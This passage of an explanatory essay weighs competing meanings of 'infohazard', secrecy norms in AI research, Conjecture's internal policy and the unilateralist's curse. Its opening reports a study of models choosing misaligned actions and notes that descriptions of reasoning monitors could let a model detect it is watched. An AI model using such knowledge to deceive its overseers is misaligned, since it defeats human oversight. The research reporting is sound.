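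Good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted through further training. Tice and colleagues then trained all four versions in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless after this training, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one with ordinary text. The version with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training, but bad examples added only late in the first stage of training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

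The experiment used models far weaker than the leading ones and trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. Still, the results give people who write about AI risk little reason to stop. Adding good examples to ordinary text lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for removing discussion of AI, and a developer can add them without asking anyone else to stop writing.

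Tice and colleagues think it may still be necessary to remove some material from training data, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A model trained on these descriptions might be able to detect when it was being monitored. Such descriptions are more like a weapon recipe than a bad role model, because they would mainly help a model that was already inclined to deceive people.

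## Which meaning should the word keep?

In 2020 Georgia Ray, who blogs as eukaryote, proposed keeping "infohazard" for everything Bostrom meant by it and giving information that harms the person who knows it its own name. In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed using "infohazard" only for information that harms the knower and finding a new name for the kind that endangers society. Neither usage has become standard, and some people think the word makes it too easy to hide things, whichever meaning it has.

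### The case for the broad sense

In *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, Ray (2020) says she had heard the word used in two ways. People who worried about dangerous biology used it for information that someone could misuse, such as a laboratory procedure. In what she calls more esoteric conversations, it meant information that might harm whoever knew it. Ray favored the first meaning because Bostrom had coined the term and he and like-minded researchers were using it professionally. She listed five publications as evidence, including Esvelt's article on pandemics.

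She suggested "cognitohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it. Her example was the knowledge that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish, a chewy candy, whenever she wants one. This endangers only people who love the candy, so she would call it a "potential cognitohazard" if someone shouted it into a crowd. She also pointed out that "hazard" describes a kind of thing, not how bad it is, so a spoiler is an infohazard just as a paper cut is an injury.

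Ray's post originally used the term "memetic hazard". A commenter from Convergence Analysis objected that a meme is any idea that passes from person to person, true or false, so information hazards should be a kind of memetic hazard, not the other way round. Convergence was about to publish something on harmful ideas under that name, and Ray then switched to "cognitohazard".

William Bradshaw, who also worked on information hazards, then objected to Convergence's plan. Several people had already asked him about "memetic hazards", meaning information that harms the person who knows it. He compared the likely confusion to that between the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, which are three different bodies. He argued that a second name for the same thing is a nuisance, but moving an existing name to a different thing is worse, because people keep using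 both meanings. Convergence published its post later that month as "Memetic downside risks". Bradshaw's argument also counts against Yudkowsky's later proposal, which would have required biologists to give up a word they were already using.

### Names for knower-harming information

Ray borrowed "cognitohazard" from the SCP Foundation stories. Her meaning differs from the one in SCP Wiki's *Glossary of Terms*, although she thought the stories' writers used the word as she did. The glossary defines a cognitohazard as an object that is dangerous to perceive, by sight, sound or any other sense. Merely hearing about one has no effect. An infohazard, by the glossary's definition, acts whenever someone mentions or describes it.

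By these definitions, the deadly image in "BLIT" is a cognitohazard. Spoilers and the news about the candy are closer to infohazards, because the harm comes from being told. Wiktionary similarly defines *cognitohazard* as a sensory signal that directly causes harmful effects, which fits the flickering Japanese cartoon better than any spoiler. Readers who know "cognitohazard" from fiction could therefore think it excludes most of what Ray wanted it to cover.

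Other people found "cognitohazard" too narrow because "cognito-" suggests trouble with thinking. One LessWrong member would use it for basilisks but not for spoilers. Another pointed out that the harm is often emotional, and said they could not spend long on forums full of despairing people without becoming gloomy, even though nothing they read there was new to them.

In *Information hazards: a very simple typology*, Bradshaw (2020) shortened Anders Sandberg's term "direct information hazard" to "direct hazard", and chose it because "cognitohazard" and "memetic hazard" sounded too esoteric. The other two categories in the typology cover harm that comes through someone's actions. "Capability hazards" give other people new ways to harm you or what you value, through malice or by accident. "Mindset hazards" are truths that combine with people's existing beliefs or biases and lead them to act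 badly.

A reader asked where Sandberg had proposed this scheme, and Bradshaw answered that he had learned of it from conversations and shared documents and knew of no citable source. Someone later found a video of a talk, perhaps the one advertised in *July 5 Anders Sandberg on Information Hazards SSC Online*.

The term's meaning has already drifted, partly because it has no fixed definition. Bradshaw counts any information that makes the person who has it suffer or get less done, including distracting political news. Liu and Writer, who also follow Sandberg, put spoilers and temptations in a separate group. "Capability hazard" could mislead newcomers because "capabilities" already means what AI systems can do in AI research. They might think a recipe for a virus doesn't count, though it is one of Bradshaw's standard cases.

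### The case for the narrow sense

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt a typical person and might benefit her, since she could sell the secret or use it for conquest. But society would rather that nobody knew than that everybody did. He viewed the genetic sequence of smallpox the same way, and did not expect reading it to damage his own thinking. He argued that "infohazard" should refer only to the stranger case of information that the hearer would rather not know.

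In his earlier reply to Taylor, he already wanted to reserve the technical term for something rarer than an ordinary secret. But at that time he counted harm to groups as well as to individuals, so he would presumably have called the household bomb a group infohazard. By July 2022 he wanted to keep the two separate.

Information like the household bomb recipe needed its own name because "secret" does not describe it well. An ordinary secret protects one party at another's expense, whereas the bomb recipe would endanger even the people who knew it once enough others did too. Yudkowsky had first posted a longer version of his argument on Facebook, where people suggested "malinfo" and "sociohazard", and he preferred "sociohazard". LessWrong members discussed "outfohazard" and "communohazard". One thought "outfohazard" would work very well as a retort to "infohazard" but would baffle people who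 heard it alone. Another thought "exfohazard", from the Latin prefix *ex-*, was an improvement, and some writers have since adopted it. Liu and Writer credit Yudkowsky with using it, and explain it as short for "external information hazard".

### What readers said

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky disagreed about which meaning people already had in mind. One member called the definition in Bostrom's paper the natural reference point, since people can settle on it without discussing it first, and thought that a new one would cause needless confusion. Somebody else answered that people who appeal to the paper don't follow it either. Its definition also covers a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival, and hardly anyone would call the rival's knowledge an infohazard. A defender of the broad sense replied that context makes the meaning clear, and that everyone knows what he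 means if he calls writing about some AI system "infohazardous". That is probably true among his colleagues, but the people who get confused are outside that group.

A member called Buck argued that "infohazard" should keep meaning information dangerous to society, because that concept is more important and comes up more often. He wanted Yudkowsky to promote "cognitohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it, because Yudkowsky had more influence over the people who associated "infohazard" with that meaning. Importance is a good reason to give a concept a short name, but newcomers may still misunderstand the name.

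Another member had learned the word from fiction, such as the web serial *Worth the Candle*, and thought that novelists would be even harder than scholars to persuade to change their usage. Even if every novelist switched to "cognitohazard", people who had never heard of the distinction would assume that the two words meant the same thing. This member would not use "hazard" for information that doesn't harm the person who hears it. If rich people who wanted to keep everyone else poor started calling money a "finance-hazard", the member argued, we would see that as an attempt to manipulate us.

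Popular reference works give some support to the narrower sense, information that directly harms the person who knows it. The Wiktionary entry reproduced in *"infohazard" meaning in English* (April 2025) lists this sense first and labels it "chiefly science fiction". Both of the entry's dated quotations, from a 2019 book about AI and a *Psychology Today* article of the same year, illustrate it. The second sense, information that someone can use to cause harm, has no quotation. Know Your Meme's *Infohazard* (2023) mentions risks to the individual "or other people", but its examples include Roko's basilisk and the Game, a joke that you lose by remembering it. People outside biology and AI probably meet the narrower sense first. Within those fields, Bostrom's paper, the biosecurity literature and an international report support the broad sense.

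Some members doubted that anyone needed jargon. One pointed out that "harmful info" has no more syllables than "infohazard" and that everybody understands it. Another suggested saying that it would be bad for this information to spread, and adding whether it would be bad for the individual or the community.

### Dangerous if true

Some ideas don't fit any of these names, because nobody knows whether they are true. In *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (2023), the LessWrong member jimrandomh argued that really dangerous information is fairly rare, and that ideas that are probably false but would be dangerous if true are far more common. His examples were untested insights into how to build dangerous technologies, and most scenarios like Roko's.

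He called such an idea a "fork hazard". Spreading it is dangerous if it is true, and does no good and probably a little harm if it is false, so he concluded that one should keep quiet either way. He had seen onlookers misread this silence. Some inferred that the basilisk argument worked, and others that anyone who kept quiet about it must be stupid enough to believe it. With designs for powerful AI, he had seen people dismiss a cautious person as too credulous, since nearly all such designs fail.

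A fork hazard differs from what Convergence Analysis calls a "potential information hazard" in that the uncertainty is about whether the idea is true. Readers mostly accepted the distinction but not the name, which one thought people would confuse with other hazards. Suggestions included "conditional infohazard" and "infohazardous if true", though one member worried that speakers would drop the "if true".

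The argument for silence has two weaknesses. First, as one reply pointed out, false ideas can be dangerous too. Hopes of finding a Northwest Passage led to many European expeditions, and an exciting but mistaken idea about AI could likewise inspire people to try similar ideas that work. Second, the argument ignores the benefits of sharing. If a proposed method for controlling AI is true, it may be valuable as well as dangerous. Researchers also usually find out whether an idea is false by showing it to one another, so someone who keeps every uncertain idea secret may never learn which ones needed to be.

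### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

Taylor made a more basic complaint in December 2021. She argued that people talking a lot about infohazards is evidence that their interests conflict and that someone may be hiding the conflict.

She first went through 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper and judged that 21 involved at least a possible conflict: 12 clearly involved adversaries, 5 included situations with adversaries, 2 might involve them, and 2 involved people whose interests differed significantly. The other 12, such as spoilers and disappointments, mostly involved people who did not behave like the ideally rational agents of decision theory. She acknowledged that this was not a strong argument, because Bostrom's examples might not be representative.

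Her list also leaves out the development hazard, which includes a cheaper way to train AI. She often classified a type by the example that came after it. For instance, she counted the data hazard as adversarial because Bostrom goes on to discuss malicious users. But officials who withhold a pathogen's genome from a virologist may have no conflict with the virologist, only with some other reader they can't identify.

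Her theoretical argument is better. It rests on Good's theorem and on how hard she found it to construct cases, like the two coffee shops, in which knowledge hurts people who share a goal. If information seldom hurts people who want the same things, frequent warnings about harmful information suggest that the people involved want different things.

Taylor was most suspicious of people who withhold a fact for the hearer's own good. Cult leaders often tell followers that they are not ready for some piece of knowledge, whereas companies that compete openly don't pretend to guard their trade secrets for their rivals' benefit. Followers can't check the leader's claim without the knowledge being withheld. The leader has also learned it and rarely seems to regret it, which suggests a double standard.

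Some invented numbers show how much suspicion is reasonable. Suppose 10 of every 100 leaders keep secrets to stay in control, and 9 of those 10 say the secrecy is for their followers' own good. Of the 90 honest leaders, 9 have reason to say the same. A follower who hears this should then think there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is controlling her, up from 10 percent. That is a large increase, but half the leaders who say this are honest. Among people who talk about novels, almost everyone who withholds an ending means well, so the same words should cause hardly any suspicion.

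Spoilers also show a weakness in the argument about regret. A friend who knows how a novel ends doesn't regret knowing, because he found out by reading the book, and he wants you to be able to do the same. He can also tell you that he is holding back the ending and let you decide whether to hear it. People at risk of Huntington's disease make the same kind of choice when a doctor offers them a test. Taylor's suspicion is much weaker when the hearer gets this choice. But describing a secret can sometimes give it away, as when someone warns you that a novel has a twist and you start looking for it.

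A company can keep a training method secret without claiming to protect the people who would otherwise learn it. Taylor's advice to work out who gains from secrecy and who loses still applies. If the company withholds its method, its competitors lose, and so do patients who would have benefited from faster medical research. The company keeps its lead, and the public may gain time to prepare for more powerful AI. The company's interest in secrecy is a good reason to check its claims about public safety, but those claims could still be true.

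Taylor also noticed that people use the word both seriously, to justify keeping information within a small inner circle, and jokingly, to make a fact sound forbidden and enticing. The label may therefore attract the people it is supposed to put off.

### Covering up wrongdoing

A commenter called localdeity raised a related problem under Yudkowsky's post. Most people who hear "infohazard" will think of information that everybody should want suppressed, but Bostrom's definition also covers information that only the speaker wants suppressed. Suppose a manager says that news of his department's blunder is an infohazard. He is right by Bostrom's definition, since the news could harm the department, but his listeners may conclude that the news would harm them.

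If challenged, the manager can retreat to the definition and say he only meant there were downsides. Localdeity compared this to the "motte and bailey", in which a speaker makes a bold claim, defends a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. Localdeity's own example was a church that learns its priest molested children twenty years ago. Someone could say that the news would break the churchgoers' hearts and weaken their faith, and it might, but parents would have an urgent reason to know.

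This danger remains under Yudkowsky's narrower definition. Localdeity observed that learning of someone's misconduct is nearly always at least slightly unpleasant, so a wrongdoer can always argue that the news would harm the people who heard it. A little distress therefore can't be enough, and the information must be something those people would, on balance, prefer not to know. News about the priest would not qualify, because most churchgoers would presumably want to know it.

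Localdeity proposed that listeners treat the bare word "infohazard" as meaning "information that I want suppressed" and ask for the speaker's reasons. People with good reasons could state them, or use a more specific term such as "existential infohazard". Localdeity was also uneasy that anyone wanted a short word for information to suppress, since languages tend to have short words for common things. Another member thought localdeity was reading too much into the word's shortness, because bloggers shorten everything.

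One critic answered that the word makes little difference, because a dishonest speaker could make the same case with any term for information that harms a community. The critic thought that calling speakers corrupt because of their choice of word won't convince anybody, and that it would be better to explain why the churchgoers should know. Localdeity agreed that people could argue this way without the word, but thought the word made it easier and gave them some deniability. Both sides argued from invented cases, so it is hard to say how often anyone has used "infohazard" to cover something up. But the risk is easy to foresee, and Conjecture's policy guarded against it by excluding information that would only damage the company's reputation.

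Another commenter proposed that people who say information is too dangerous to spread should avoid learning it themselves. If they don't, they may only be inventing excuses for keeping it from others. This test of sincerity works poorly for discoveries, because the discoverer already knows the information, and somebody has to read a finding to judge how dangerous it is.

### Comparing the names

A good name lets a newcomer guess its meaning, fits the way people already talk, and makes it hard to hide whose interests are at stake. The answers in the table are rough.

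| Name | Would a newcomer guess the meaning? | Does it fit existing use? | Does it show who would suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Infohazard", broad sense** | Only in part | Yes, in biology and AI | No |
| **"Infohazard", for harm to the knower only** | Probably | Yes, in fiction, but not in biology | Yes, if the hearer knows the definition |
| **"Cognitohazard"** | Roughly | No, SCP and Wiktionary define it differently | More or less |
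| **"Direct information hazard"** | No | Few people use it | No |
| **"Exfohazard"** | No | Some AI safety writers use it | Only that it isn't mainly the knower |
| **"Sociohazard"** | Probably | Hardly anyone uses it | Yes, society |
| **A plain phrase, such as "upsetting to read" or "would speed up AI research"** | Yes | Yes | Usually |

None of the new names has displaced the old word. About six months after Yudkowsky's post, one member said they still mostly heard "infohazard" in its original sense, and another had never heard "exfohazard". Ray replied that "cognitohazard" had not caught on either. She still thought biologists should keep the broad sense of "infohazard", and had seldom heard it used for information that harms the person who knows it, but she acknowledged that usage in AI might differ.

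The titles in LessWrong's index show a similar pattern. Among posts published after Yudkowsky's, seven titles contain some form of "infohazard" and three contain some form of "exfohazard"; one of these contains both. No title in the whole index contains "cognitohazard" or "sociohazard", and "fork hazards" appears only in the title of the post that proposed it.

"Exfohazard" has caught on more than the other new names, but mainly among people who worry about publishing AI research. Leake uses it, and two of the three titles are by Thane Ruthenis. One of them, *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), usefully acknowledges that people disagree about what is dangerous. Even this group doesn't use the word consistently. In the discussion of *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, one commenter defends it while another writes "infohazards" about the same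 subject.

The defender explains "exfohazard" as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". That changes the meaning, because Bostrom's definition leaves open whether publication would do more good than harm. If the word already implies that nobody should release the information, anyone who applies it assumes the conclusion they need to argue for, which is close to the abuse localdeity feared.

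Yudkowsky is probably right about how newcomers hear "infohazard", but he has little chance of persuading biologists and government advisers to give up a definition they can cite. Fewer people would have to change their usage under Ray's proposal, but her new word already means something else in the fiction she took it from. Neither proposal separates a weapon recipe from a training method, although allowing only experts access helps much more with the recipe.

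It makes sense to keep "infohazard" as a loose name for the whole subject, and to say in ordinary words who might be harmed and how when the difference matters. If a colleague asks you to read a draft that "may contain an infohazard", you can't tell whether she is warning you about a disturbing idea or asking whether she should publish a discovery. She could instead write "this might upset you" or "this might speed up AI research", which are about as short.

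## How should each kind of information be handled?

If a colleague warns you that a draft might upset you, you can decide for yourself whether to read it. But if the draft might speed up AI research, she has to decide how many people should see it, because you would probably benefit from reading it while other people would bear the risk.

### When a warning is enough

Suppose 100 people read a review of a film. Learning the ending would benefit 60 of them by 1 unit each, such as anxious viewers who like to know what is coming, and harm the other 40 by 2 units each. If the reviewer prints the ending, her readers lose 20 units overall. If she leaves it out, they neither gain nor lose. If she hides it behind a spoiler tag, which shows the text only to readers who click on it, they gain 60 units, and she doesn't need to know which readers want the ending.

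Secrecy would be a mistake for information that harms the person who knows it. A doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings may be right that she would be miserable, but she might still want to know so that she can change her will or visit her sister. The choice is hers, and the doctor could ask her before the test how much she wants to hear.

Consent doesn't settle every case. A recovering alcoholic may agree to hear about a fine wine when his judgment is worst, so a friend does better to follow what he asked for when he was calmer. One person's choice to learn something can also reveal information about someone else. Suppose a woman's grandfather had Huntington's disease and her father, who is healthy so far, has refused the test. If she tests positive, her father must carry the gene too, because she inherited it through him. He never agreed to find out, but he may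 if she isn't discreet about her result.

### When a warning protects nobody

Suppose a blog post describes a cheaper way to train AI models and opens with a warning that the method could bring dangerous AI closer. A thousand people see the warning. Ten of them work at companies that could use the method, and they read on, perhaps more eagerly than before. The warning deters only two hundred readers, who are worried about AI and would have done no harm.

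The author has to limit circulation instead. She could keep the method to herself, delay publication, leave out the details or show the draft to a few people she trusts. She should choose those people by where they work and whether they will keep quiet. Choosing them for their expertise, as one might with a weapon recipe, doesn't help much, since the experts are the people who would use the method.

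Consent still matters a little, because people who join a secret project take on the kind of burden that Taylor described at MIRI. It is fair to ask for their consent before telling them anything.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) describes how the company tried to limit the spread of information among its own staff. It labels every project *secret*, *private* or *public*. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who know about it, and they may discuss it only with one another, except for details that the whole group has agreed to release more widely. A private project is open to particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and one other lab. Staff may discuss a public project with anyone.

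Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. The last column below gives Conjecture's figures, and the middle column applies the same calculation to a list of five people.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
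|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that people's lapses are independent. Colleagues with the same habits and training will tend to be similarly careful, which makes it more likely that all of them keep the secret. But that chance falls over time. If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret for one year, and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance that all 30 keep it for ten years is only about 5 percent. Conjecture remarked that short timelines help with this, since nobody would have to stay silent for long.

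Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, was its "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to give a reason if he refused. Releasing information was much harder. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for that outside role.

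The policy lists five examples of information to protect. Three are code that trains networks faster, a technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are the fact that Conjecture used a published technique for faster training, and the fact that it was interested in one. Staff were not to reveal either, because that would draw attention to the technique. Leake later gave the same reason for not pointing to published ideas.

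Conjecture also expected employees who were asked directly to admit that they were hiding something and explain why. The company said it would dismiss anyone who leaked information intentionally, including senior managers, but it promised leniency for mistakes so that people would report them quickly. It designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks and left protection from spies to other policies.

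In notes for employees, Conjecture acknowledged that secret work can be isolating, especially for young immigrants whose friends are mostly colleagues. It treated this partly as a security problem, because lonely people are more likely to talk. Its suggestions, which it offered as ideas to consider rather than promises, included giving everyone some projects that aren't secret and adding to each group a confidant who knows the outline of the work but not the details.

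### What became of the policy

Conjecture made the policy binding on all employees. Its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reports that by November 2022 many people had praised the policy, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. New AI systems kept appearing at the same rate. The retrospective doesn't report how many projects were secret, whether anything leaked or how much time the rules took up.

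A separate version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), has the same three labels and the same coordinator. It lists the coordinator's successors by job title instead of name and omits the suggested outside reviewers.

One reader of the original complained that it set out a procedure but no test for what was dangerous. Apart from the five examples, it left that judgment to the coordinator and the project leaders. Another expected the coordinator to become a bottleneck. If he was busy, a team might wait weeks for permission to consult someone who could have saved it months. A third noticed that because release required unanimous agreement, a secret became harder to release as more people learned it, even though widely known secrets are the least likely to stay secret.

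Critics of Conjecture argued in 2023 that the policy gave its chief executive too much power. Only he could see everything, so employees might not know whether their employer was adding to the danger from AI. The policy also had no legal force, and management could drop it at any time. By then the company had begun a new line of research and was withholding part of the plan as an infohazard, so outsiders had difficulty judging whether the plan was good.

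The arithmetic about trust is sound, and short lists are a sensible response to it. But a policy like this can limit only what Conjecture's own staff reveal. It does nothing about a competitor who makes the same discovery, and the company's retrospective gives no evidence that the policy slowed anyone down.

### Other people's secrets

Researchers outside a company have no coordinator to consult, and they disagree about what is dangerous. In 2023 Ruthenis proposed that if a colleague confides an idea she considers an exfohazard, you should keep it to yourself even if you think it is trivial or wrong, unless you already knew it or later work it out on your own.

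He argues that alignment researchers hold very different views of AI risk, and nobody knows whose view is right. If everyone felt free to repeat whatever seemed harmless to them, a researcher who was right about a danger would have to watch her findings leak or stop confiding in anyone. Without the exception for what you know independently, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning birds by telling you they were an exfohazard. With the exception, people can safely tell you secrets, since hearing a secret from them makes you no more likely to spread it.

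Ruthenis admitted that this safety is incomplete. You might use the idea in your own research, or it might nudge you toward rediscovering it and sincerely believing you found it yourself.

A commenter objected that the rule seemed to give the most worried person a veto. If Alice told you about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous, Bob could stop you from discussing it. Some people think almost everything about AI is dangerous, so hardly anyone could discuss anything. Ruthenis replied that he had meant only the person who told you, so only Alice would have a veto. The commenter accepted this version but thought it added little to the ordinary rule against repeating what people tell you in confidence.

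Ruthenis saw a reason to spell it out anyway. People understand that a friend's personal secret belongs to the friend, but an exfohazard looks more like a claim about the world, so someone who disagrees with the claim may feel free to ignore a request to keep it secret.

The commenter who had objected then restated the rule in terms of time. Under this version, you must keep what you are told secret until the date you would have learned it on your own. If you would have found an idea within a week, you keep it secret for a week. This limits the harm from confiding in you to what your own research would have caused anyway, but it requires an honest guess about when you would have had the idea, and most ideas seem obvious once you have heard them.

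### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement causes more trouble when several people hold the same secret and any one of them can release it. Suppose ten researchers separately discover a training method whose publication would do more harm than good. All want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. With one researcher, the chance of publication would be 10 percent. With ten, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 65 percent.

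Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect and built a general model of it. Each person estimates the value of an action with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, a single person mistakes it for a good one about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is about 97 percent. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

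Bostrom and colleagues give the design of the hydrogen bomb as one historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the magazine's opinion was enough to overrule four governments, though they don't say it was wrong.

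The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. A researcher can make a similar correction. Her decision matters only if the other nine people who know about the method stay silent, which would probably mean they judged it too dangerous to publish. She should count their silence as evidence even if she has never met them. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1.

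This correction requires her to guess how many others know, which researchers can seldom do just after a discovery. Talking it over would be simpler, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the dispute may be about whether to share the information at all. Trusted outside reviewers, like those Conjecture wanted, are a compromise. A few more people learn the secret, but the decision doesn't depend on one person's optimism.

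The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something. Conjecture required every member of a private project to agree before publication. Suppose five people have written a paper that would do more good than harm, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one objects is 41 percent, whereas a majority vote would block the paper less than 1 percent of the time. Majority rule would also protect against a single overconfident member who wanted to publish something harmful, if the others could enforce the result.

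### Is unilateral action usually bad?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning people in this position would act alone less often. They concede that the principle might have done harm in the past, since many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, develops this concession into an objection. It cites people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty and fear of punishment, and that a general rule of deference would add one more. It argues instead that anyone who wants to stop a particular action should have to show what harm it would do.

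Some respondents agreed that this was true in the past but thought that newer technologies were more likely to have irreversible global effects. Another pointed out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that publication would be harmful. Similarly, if nine of ten AI companies that discover a method keep it secret to stay ahead of their rivals, the tenth learns little about its dangers from their silence.

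One commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". People should form their own opinions, because a group in which everyone defers has only one opinion to go on, but combine those opinions before doing anything important. This seems right for publication, because a researcher can't take back a published paper but can still publish after waiting a month to ask three well-informed people.

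### The case against secrecy

Beren Millidge writes in *Intellectual progress in 2022* (2023) that he worked at Conjecture, mostly on explaining what happens inside language models. He says he joined the alignment community convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, but experience changed his mind. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he describes problems he had seen himself, though he doesn't say where.

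His main complaint is that secrecy prevents feedback. Most clever ideas in machine learning fail when tried, and nobody can tell from a description which ones will work. Someone who thinks an idea is dangerous doesn't test it or show it to a critic. She may not even search the literature, because there seems to be no point in checking whether an idea she won't pursue is new. Several times, someone told him they had an idea that might greatly advance AI, and when he finally heard it, it had been in print for years with mixed results. A gap in the literature can also mislead people. Researchers seldom publish failures, so some student may have already tried the obvious idea and given up.

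Secrecy also brings status. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show otherwise without seeing the idea. Beren compares this to a party where socialist intellectuals all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them. Inside an organization, access to secrets marks rank. A manager can defend any decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share, and a dishonest one can use secrecy rules against whistleblowers.

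Beren doesn't oppose all secrecy. He thinks that someone who finds a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share it. But he would let people call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

- It advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
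- The machine learning community doesn't already know it.
- It has no bearing on safety.

One reader thought these conditions too strict. To learn whether an idea works at scale, somebody has to run the experiment that would advance AI. And if the path to powerful AI needs a new approach, its early pieces won't beat existing systems, just as the first rocket engines would have looked useless beside airplanes. The reader suggested asking instead whether other people will find the idea before powerful AI arrives. If they will, a safety researcher can work on something else until they do, and loses little by waiting if the idea turns out to be wrong.

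The last condition is also hard to defend. A finding that saves safety researchers one month and AI developers four has a bearing on safety, so it wouldn't count as an infohazard under Beren's test, but the reasoning behind differential progress implies that it should be held back. Beren's criticism of how people use secrecy is stronger than his proposed alternative. The criticism rests on one person's observations, but the incentives he describes are easy to recognize. Some of them also have an easy remedy, since a researcher with a supposedly dangerous idea can at least search the literature without telling anyone.

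### Should newcomers worry?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda made a narrower argument in reply to a newcomer who had urged alignment researchers to assess the dangers of their work before publishing. Nanda wrote that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He argued that their early work is very unlikely to affect anything, and that the worry makes them anxious and more likely to leave. He thought even a rule that they should consult someone senior has a drawback, because many people find it intimidating to ask. The point that publication is irreversible did not persuade him, because the same is true of almost any comment on the internet, and he thought what matters is how much harm publication is likely to do.

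Suppose, for illustration, that one newcomer's project in a thousand contains something dangerous, and that requiring everyone to consult an expert causes one newcomer in twenty to give up. The field would lose 50 researchers for every dangerous result the rule catches. That could be worth it if the result would bring powerful AI a year closer, but not if it would bring it a few hours closer.

Another commenter, who feared that alignment research had already sped up AI considerably, agreed with Nanda about beginners but worried about experienced researchers who had made real progress on the big problems. The newcomer eventually agreed too, and added a note to the post saying that someone so new to the field couldn't judge which research was dangerous, and that excessive caution had slowed their own progress. Leake's advice to withhold even results with small effects would burden beginners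 the most, though they are the least likely to have anything dangerous to withhold.

### Is alignment a field or a project?

Beren argues more broadly that science advances because many people build on one another's results. If only the machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to read about later advances, almost everyone who has since contributed would have stayed out of the field. He doubts that a small circle of trusted people could solve alignment, and expects its members would be too busy judging requests to think. Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers and share their work freely, so in his view alignment researchers need to share more than they do now.

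A reply on LessWrong rejected the comparison with science on the grounds that a field of research tries to find out everything about its subject, whereas solving alignment is a single engineering project that needs only the facts that help to finish it. Small groups have completed large projects, such as compilers. Alignment researchers also have to finish before somebody else builds a dangerous AI, so openness that helps both sides equally could leave the researchers with a better theory but too little time to use it. Somebody suggested calling exfohazards "trade secrets", since people who find the idea of dangerous knowledge pretentious accept that companies have trade secrets.

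The comparison with compilers has a weakness. Compiler writers know what their program should do, can test whether it does, and can draw on decades of published theory. Nobody yet knows how to test whether a very capable AI will remain safe, so alignment still needs the exploratory work that benefits most from outside criticism.

Other commenters argued over whether a few people can supply the important ideas. One gave the example of Claude Shannon, who worked out the mathematical theory of information at Bell Labs. His theory surprised nearly everyone, because few people had seen that there was a general problem to solve. By contrast, several groups were already close to inventing the transistor, which also came from Bell Labs. Another commenter replied that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, when Shannon was twelve, and doubted that Shannon's theory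 had led to practical devices much sooner.

If alignment depends on a rare insight like Shannon's, keeping it within a small team could delay its misuse for years. If alignment depends on thousands of small results, secrecy would mostly slow down the people trying to make AI safe. Much current work looks like the second case, since researchers have to test and monitor particular systems. That favors publishing by default, except for results that clearly help capabilities more than safety.

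### What AI companies publish

The largest AI companies have become more secretive, mainly for commercial reasons. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing both competition and safety. The following year it withheld the method behind o1. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and that papers on generative AI it considered strategic had to wait six months.

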